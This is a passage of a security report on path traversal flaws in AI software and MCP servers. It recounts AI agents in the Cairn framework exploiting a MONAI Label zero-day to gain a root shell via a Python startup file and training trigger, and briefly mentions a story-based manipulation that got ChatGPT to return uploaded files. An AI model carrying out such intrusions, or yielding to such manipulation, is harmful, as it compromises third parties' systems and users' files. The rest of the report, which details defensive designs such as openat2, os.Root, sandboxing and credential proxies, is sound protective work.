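On 23 November 2026, CISA added a path traversal flaw in MONAI Label (CVE-2026-133968) to that catalogue. MONAI Label is an open-source program that uses AI models to help people annotate medical scans. Anyone who could contact the server could upload an image under a name that led outside the image folder, and so write a file anywhere the server's account was allowed to. Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.8 and says that version 0.8.6 fixes it.

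The attackers found the flaw using Cairn, an open-source framework in which AI agents plan and carry out attacks. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026), the operator gave the agents a list of East Asian universities' addresses and told them to obtain shell access (the ability to run commands). Over about 48 hours from 8 September, the agents worked out their own approach to each target.

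On the server running MONAI Label, the attackers went from mapping its API to writing files in about 11 minutes. In a later session, they wrote a file that Python loads automatically at startup. They then asked MONAI Label to train a model, which started a new Python process that loaded the file and gave them a root shell.

VulnCheck had suggested a similar method for h2oGPT, but an attacker there might have had to wait for a restart. The agents could start the new process themselves using MONAI Label's training feature. Because the server ran as root, they gained control of the whole system.

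Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that the agents failed to break into two other targets. They spent 16 hours and 148 actions on one, and tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations on the other. The 11 minutes therefore show how quickly agents can exploit an unprotected upload function, not how quickly they can break into a typical server.

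Amazon's security team, which uncovered the campaign, is highly confident that the flaw was unknown before the attack, because it found no earlier fix, report or advisory. It is only moderately confident that the attackers had links to China, according to IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026).

MONAI Label is the kind of AI backend in which these flaws recur, though it isn't a language-model product. It has uploads, a data folder and a process that can start other programs. Its CVE record lists the flaw under CWE-24, a narrower entry than CWE-22 that covers paths containing `../`. A count limited to CWE-22 records would therefore miss the clearest case of attackers exploiting a path flaw in AI software.

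Amazon learned of the campaign because the operator had left the Cairn server open to the internet, where anyone could see its prompts and results. More careful attackers would have left much less evidence, so the lack of reported attacks on Chainlit or gitlab-mcp only weakly suggests that nobody has tried.

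## What prevents these flaws and limits the damage?

In the MONAI Label attack, the attackers could not have uploaded a file outside the image folder if the server had generated its own file names. Running the server under an unprivileged account would have limited what their code could do afterwards. Products that handle files need both protections, since even a careful check can contain a mistake.

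### Designs that never accept a path

A visitor can't tamper with a path that the server doesn't accept. A download endpoint without paths can work like this:

1. When the model finishes a file, the backend copies it out of the sandbox into separate storage.
2. The backend creates a long random identifier for the copy and records which user owns it.
3. To download the file, the browser sends the identifier. The backend looks it up and checks that the logged-in user is the owner.
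4. The backend returns a link to the copy that works for a few minutes.

If a visitor replaces the identifier with `../../etc/hostname`, the backend finds no matching record and opens nothing.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's developer APIs both use file identifiers. OpenAI's *Retrieve container file content* describes a request for a generated file's contents, which includes a container ID, a file ID and the developer's API key. The file's path appears only in the response to a separate request for the file's details, described in OpenAI's *Retrieve container file*. In OpenAI's example, the path ends with a random-looking prefix followed by an ordinary file name. A developer who uses a returned path to decide where to save a copy, without checking it, could reintroduce path traversal on their own server.

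Anthropic's *Files API* gives every file a `file_id` and lets developers download only files that Claude's code execution tool or skills created, returning an error for uploads. ChatGPT also tended not to return uploads, but zer0dac got around that with a story about a deleted file. Anthropic's server enforces its rule, so no prompt can change it. The rule probably doesn't keep an upload's contents from the user, though, because code in the sandbox could copy them into a new file. Anthropic also rejects file names that contain a slash or backslash, so a name can't lead to another directory.

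A file ID doesn't determine who is allowed to access the file. Suppose Ana and Ben both use an app whose developer has one Anthropic API key. That key can access every file in the developer's workspace, which is a division of their Anthropic account. If the app accepted any file ID from Ben's browser, he could send the ID of Ana's file. Anthropic's server would receive a valid request from the app and let the app use her file.

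Anthropic therefore tells developers never to accept file IDs from end users and to keep their own record of which user owns each file. It also recommends a separate workspace for each customer of an app, which would keep customers' files separate even if the app's records were wrong. But an organisation can have only 100 workspaces unless it arranges for more, so an app with thousands of individual users would have to rely on its records.

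Making the IDs unguessable isn't enough, because people paste links into chats and servers write web addresses to logs. Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers issue similar IDs, called handles, to keep track of something across several calls. A server must not treat possession of a handle as authentication. The guidance recommends storing each handle with the user ID from the caller's verified login token. If a server did this with file IDs and Ben sent the ID of Ana's file, the server would search only Ben's files and find nothing.

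The link in step 4 can be signed, meaning it contains an expiry time and a signature that the storage service checks. Anyone who has the link can use it until it expires, so a few minutes is a sensible limit. The file can stay in storage for much longer, and a user who clicks again gets a new link. Anthropic lets developers set an uploaded file to expire after one hour to 90 days; otherwise it stays until someone deletes it. Even after a file expires, Anthropic may keep its contents for a while for safety review.

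This design has some drawbacks for users. A copy goes out of date when the model edits the original. A generated web page that loads `images/chart.png` breaks if the page and the image have unrelated identifiers, unless the product also stores a table of names for that page. Someone who receives a shared conversation can't open its files until the product adds a rule for sharing.

A chat product can use identifiers instead of file paths despite the drawbacks. A coding agent can't easily do this, because a software project is a tree of named files, and its code refers to those files by path.

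### Letting the operating system enforce the boundary

When a program has to accept a path, the five-step check shown earlier is a reasonable start. It compares whole directory names, but it doesn't prevent the race in which an attacker swaps in a link after the check but before the program opens the file.

Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, considers validating the path beforehand sufficient if attackers have no access to the local file system. One of Neil's examples of such access is a container runtime that lets untrusted code use part of that file system. Many products run model-written code this way, so the race between checking a path and opening it is a realistic concern for them.

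Linux can close it with `openat2`, a system call (a request that a program makes to the kernel). The program opens the base directory once and keeps it open. For each request, it gives the kernel that directory, the untrusted path and a flag called `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. In pseudocode:

```python
base = open_directory("/srv/charts")
file = openat2(base, name, resolve=RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS)
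```

The kernel follows the path one name at a time and stops with an error if any step would leave the base directory. If the lookup succeeds, the program receives an open file instead of a path, so an attacker has no second lookup to interfere with.

An attacker could still try to move a directory while the kernel is resolving a path through it, so that the next `..` leads higher than it should. According to the Linux manual page *openat2(2)*, the kernel returns an error if it can't rule this out, and the program can retry.

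The other flag in the example blocks magic links, which are entries in `/proc` that behave like symbolic links but can lead straight to an object such as an open file. A magic link inside a container may lead to something outside it. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks magic links too, but the manual warns that this may change and recommends setting both flags.

The programming language Go has offered similar protection since version 1.24 through a type called `os.Root`. For a single file, using it can be a one-line change:

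```go
f, err := os.Open(filepath.Join("/srv/charts", name))  // can leave the directory
f, err := os.OpenInRoot("/srv/charts", name)           // stops at ".." or a link leading out
```

`os.Root` can also create and delete files, so a program that extracted ZIP archives through it would be safe from Zip Slip. Neil recommends it for nearly any code that joins a fixed directory to an externally supplied filename, but not for a command-line program that writes wherever its user asks. That exception seldom applies to an agent's tools, because the model often chooses the path and may have taken it from untrusted text.

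The three methods differ in what they let through:

| Situation | Resolve, compare, then open | `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Go's `os.Root` |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker swaps in a link to an outside file after the check | Can open the outside file | Refuses | Refuses |
| A symbolic link gives the full path of another file in the same directory | Opens it | Refuses | Refuses |
| Someone has mounted another folder inside the directory | Opens files in it | Opens files in it, unless a further flag forbids this | Opens files in it |
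| A hard link in the directory names an outside file | Opens it | Opens it | Opens it |
| Where it works | Nearly everywhere | Linux 5.6 or later | Go 1.24 or later |

The main drawback for users is that the links in the second row are rejected, even though some harmless projects contain them. `openat2` has an alternative flag, `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, which treats the base directory as the root of the file system. A link to `/images/logo.png` then leads to `images/logo.png` inside the base directory. This suits a program that reads a container's files from outside and needs `/mnt/data` to refer to the container's own directory.

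Neil explains that `os.Root` doesn't block mounted folders because only root can create the mounts in question, whereas ordinary users can create symbolic links. According to comments in Go's source code, `os.Root` doesn't block special files in `/proc` or device files either, so a developer shouldn't choose a base directory that contains them.

The standard C library on Linux has no function for `openat2`, so C programs have to make the system call directly. The older `openat` isn't a substitute. It can start from a chosen directory, but a proposal by Go's developers notes that by default it still accepts absolute paths, and `..` or links that lead outside that directory.

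Node.js is more limited because its file functions don't include the `openat` family. Neil reports that even `os.Root` is open to the race when a Go program runs as JavaScript and depends on those functions. Many MCP servers run on Node.js, and Node files accounted for more than half of the static warnings in *My Credentials, Please*. A Node server can still make the five-step check, but if an attacker may be able to change files while the server runs, something outside the server also has to confine it.

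### A download endpoint, rebuilt and tested

Even with identifiers, some program has to open the original file when it copies it out of the sandbox. The user can't edit that path in a browser, but code in the sandbox can choose the file's name and create links. A sound endpoint therefore needs a safe way to open the file and an ownership check. In this pseudocode, `open_beneath` stands for `openat2` with the flags above, or for Go's equivalent:

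```python
def publish(session, path):                       # when the model finishes a file
    source = open_beneath(session.outputs, path)  # None if the kernel refuses
    if source is None or not source.is_regular_file():
        return REFUSED
    key = random_token()                          # the copy's name in storage
    storage.save(key, source)
    file_id = random_token()                      # what the browser will see
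    files[file_id] = {"owner": session.user, "key": key}
    return file_id

def download(request):
    user = require_login(request)
    record = files.get(request.file_id)
    if record is None or record["owner"] != user:
        return NOT_FOUND
    return redirect(storage.temporary_link(record["key"], minutes=5))
```

The backend sets `session.outputs` when it starts the sandbox. The model never supplies it, whereas Codex used a working directory supplied by the model as its boundary. `download` returns the same response for a missing file as for one that belongs to someone else, so a visitor can't use it to find out which identifiers exist.

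If the model refers to a file as `/mnt/data/revenue.png`, the backend removes the leading `/mnt/data/` and passes `revenue.png` to `publish`. A mistake in that step might make a download fail or return the wrong output file, but it couldn't open a file outside the folder. zer0dac's path would fail at `test.html`. If another component had already reduced the path to `/etc/passwd`, the kernel would reject that too.

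The test needs two users' sessions, `ana` and `ben`. Ana's output folder is `/srv/out/ana`, and `fetch` requests a download in a given session and follows the link:

```python
make_file("/srv/out/ana/chart.png", "a chart")
make_file("/srv/out/ana-old/tax.csv", "a secret")
make_file("/srv/secret.txt", "a secret")
make_link("/srv/out/ana/latest.png", target="/srv/secret.txt")

chart = publish(ana, "chart.png")
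assert fetch(ana, chart) == "a chart"       # ordinary use still works

for path in ["../ana-old/tax.csv",          # sibling directory
             "/srv/secret.txt",             # absolute path
             "latest.png"]:                 # symbolic link
    assert publish(ana, path) == REFUSED
    assert fetch(ana, path) == NOT_FOUND

assert fetch(ben, chart) == NOT_FOUND       # another user's identifier
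```

In `publish`, the kernel refuses all three paths. `download` looks them up as record names, not paths, and finds no match. Ben's request uses a real identifier, so only the ownership check stops it. The test of ordinary use is needed because an endpoint that refused every request would pass the other tests.

The server's account must be able to read both secret files during the test, because a permission error could otherwise hide a missing check. It also helps to run the same attacks against the old endpoint, where at least one should succeed if the test works. The test has to send its requests exactly as written, with nothing collapsing the dot segments on the way.

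These tests don't cover the race. A tester could have another program swap a directory for a link while `publish` runs, but even if thousands of attempts failed, the next one might succeed. It's better to rely on the kernel's guarantee here than on a test.

The endpoint also can't check whether Ana meant to publish a file. If hostile text leads the model to put her private notes in a chart, `publish` will copy the chart and record her as the owner. An attacker would still need a way to get it from her account.

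### Containment for when a check fails

The new endpoint protects only the requests that go through it. In Gradio's FileExplorer, one method used a helper to reject unsafe paths and another method in the same component didn't. Any large product may have a similar gap, so it makes sense to limit what the process can reach and what a thief can do with the result:

| Measure | What it limits | What it misses | What it costs |
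|---|---|---|---|
| An unprivileged account | Files that belong to root or other accounts | The process's own environment, and everything else its account can read | Little on a server |
| Few mounted files | Files that the process can see at all | Anything in the mounted folders | Users have to select folders, and some tasks need more than they selected |
| Landlock or Seatbelt rules | Files outside a list of allowed directories | Anything on the list | Someone has to write the list and keep it up to date |
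| Restricted outbound traffic | Where stolen data can go, and which services SSRF can reach | Leaks through permitted services | Package installation and calls to new services can fail |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | What a thief can do, and for how long | Anything the credential allows before it expires | More setup, and tasks that stop when a renewal fails |
| Credentials outside the process | Theft of the credential itself | Misuse of it through the process | Another component to run and secure |

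Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS restrict a process's access to files beyond the ordinary permissions. They are most useful for local MCP servers, which can otherwise read everything the user can. For a server that manages the Git repository in Ana's `shop` folder, the rules might look like this:

```
read and write:   /home/ana/shop
read only:        the server's program, its libraries, the system files it needs
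everything else:  denied
```

The server needs to write to the repository because staging a file changes Git's database. The read-only list is easier to get wrong. If one of the libraries is in Ana's home directory and she allows the whole directory, the private key in `/home/ana/keys` becomes readable again.

*My Credentials, Please* counted a case as confirmed only if Seatbelt rules stopped the attack. Their success in all 150 confirmed cases therefore shows that such rules can work on many tools, but it isn't a success rate. The tests also included an ordinary request, but one success is weak evidence of how often the rules would interfere with a user's work over a month.

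Rules that restrict each tool separately can also fail when the tools are used together. One tool might write an attacker's text to a file that another tool then reads and acts on, even though both stay within their own rules.

The NSA recommends isolating each tool with AppContainer on Windows, or with seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux on Linux. Seccomp alone won't keep a tool inside a directory, because it restricts which system calls a process may make but can't filter them by path.

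**Restricting outbound traffic** can keep a file's contents from reaching the attacker, though it doesn't prevent the file from being read. The NSA recommends an outgoing proxy that permits only particular addresses and access methods. Permitting a whole service is much weaker. Pluto Security points out that a filter that allowed GitLab would not have stopped the theft of gitlab-mcp's token, because the token left through GitLab itself.

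The same proxy can block requests to internal addresses, including the cloud metadata service that Chainlit's SSRF could reach. Model Context Protocol warns developers not to write this check by hand, because attackers can write internal addresses in unusual forms that a simple check misses.

This check is also open to a race, because a domain name can point to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one when the program connects. The guidance suggests reusing the result of the name lookup, so the program connects to the address it checked. Redirects need the same check, since a permitted address can forward the request to an internal one.

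**Credentials.** A process can use a service without holding the key for it:

```
tool  →  request without a key  →  proxy checks it and adds the key  →  service
```

If a proxy had held gitlab-mcp's token and added it to requests, `/proc/self/environ` would not have contained the token. A stranger could still have used the server's tools, because the proxy would have added the token to their requests as well. The actual fix required a login to connect but left the file-reading tool unchanged, so keeping the token elsewhere would still add some protection. A proxy can also be configured to allow only the operations the tool needs, though this means maintaining more rules.

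If the process has to hold a credential, the credential should grant only the access the job needs. A token that can read one project is much less useful to an attacker than an administrator's token for the whole organisation. A short lifetime helps when an attacker tries to use a copied token later, but an automated attack may need only seconds.

Services are also safer if they reject tokens that weren't issued for them, as the MCP specification requires servers to do. Smithery's fly.io token shows why this separation matters, since the same token worked for storing images and for controlling machines.

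Good logs can reveal a theft that other defenses failed to prevent. The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters and the identities involved. Pluto Security advises gitlab-mcp operators to check recent uploads for an attachment called `environ`. Logs can contain private file names and other sensitive data, so they need protection too.

Hosted file interfaces vary in what they record. Anthropic's can record uploads, downloads and deletions made through the API, but only for organisations that have switched on compliance logging. It does not record requests that only list files.

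### What the MCP specification and official guidance require

The MCP specification and its security guidance distinguish what developers must do from what they should do. For files, most of the firm requirements concern input:

| Rule | Who it applies to | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Validate all tool inputs | Servers | Must |
| Validate resource addresses, and sanitise the paths of `file://` resources | Servers | Must |
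| Control access to sensitive resources, and check permissions before using them | Servers | Should |
| Stay within the roots that the client provides (deprecated) | Servers | Should |
| Not treat possession of a handle as authentication | Servers | Must |
| Run local servers in a sandbox with few rights | Clients that offer one-click setup | Should |

Resources are files or other data that a server offers to clients, each under its own address. Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026) requires servers to sanitise paths to prevent traversal but doesn't explain how. "Sanitise" is a poor word for this because it suggests deleting `..` from the text, which can fail. Requiring servers to resolve the path and keep the file operation inside a configured directory would be clearer.

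The specification also leaves the boundary to the developer. One of its examples is an address template, `file:///{path}`, for files in "the project directory". The template doesn't identify that directory, so the server has to get its location from elsewhere. When a client requests a directory, the server may return several files, and it has to check each one.

Developers can avoid many of these flaws because a `file://` resource doesn't have to correspond to a real file path. A server can publish a fixed list of addresses and look up each request in a table, as with download identifiers. This works well for a known set of documents but poorly for a project whose files keep changing.

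Roots will remain in the specification for at least a year after the July 2026 version. Meanwhile, servers that use them should still check paths against them, according to Model Context Protocol. For developers replacing roots, Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a page for Python programmers, suggests taking paths as tool arguments or resource addresses. The page omits server configuration, which is safer when a directory is meant to limit the model's file access.

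The NSA's guidance goes further than the protocol's own rules on confinement. The NSA advises operators to deny a server access to any sensitive files and internal networks it doesn't need, and to scan their networks for MCP servers that accept connections without a login. Such a scan could have found an exposed copy of gitlab-mcp.

NSA also recommends running MCP servers locally when they handle private data. This keeps the data away from an outside operator, but a server on a personal computer is on the same machine as the user's documents and keys. The advice is therefore sound only if the server is also sandboxed, as NSA recommends.

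*My Credentials, Please* proposes two additions. One is a field called `fs_scope`, in which each tool would declare the files it needs to read and write. The client would show this list to the user and, after approval, have the operating system enforce it. The user would then approve both the call and a limit on the files the tool can access. But a careless developer could declare the whole home directory, and many users would probably accept it.

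The other proposal is to add a shared containment check to the kits that developers use to build MCP servers. The TypeScript kit, which many Node servers use, has no such check, so developers write their own or go without. A shared function would be easier to adopt than a protocol change and would prevent many path comparison mistakes, but with Node's current file functions it couldn't prevent the race between checking a path and using it.
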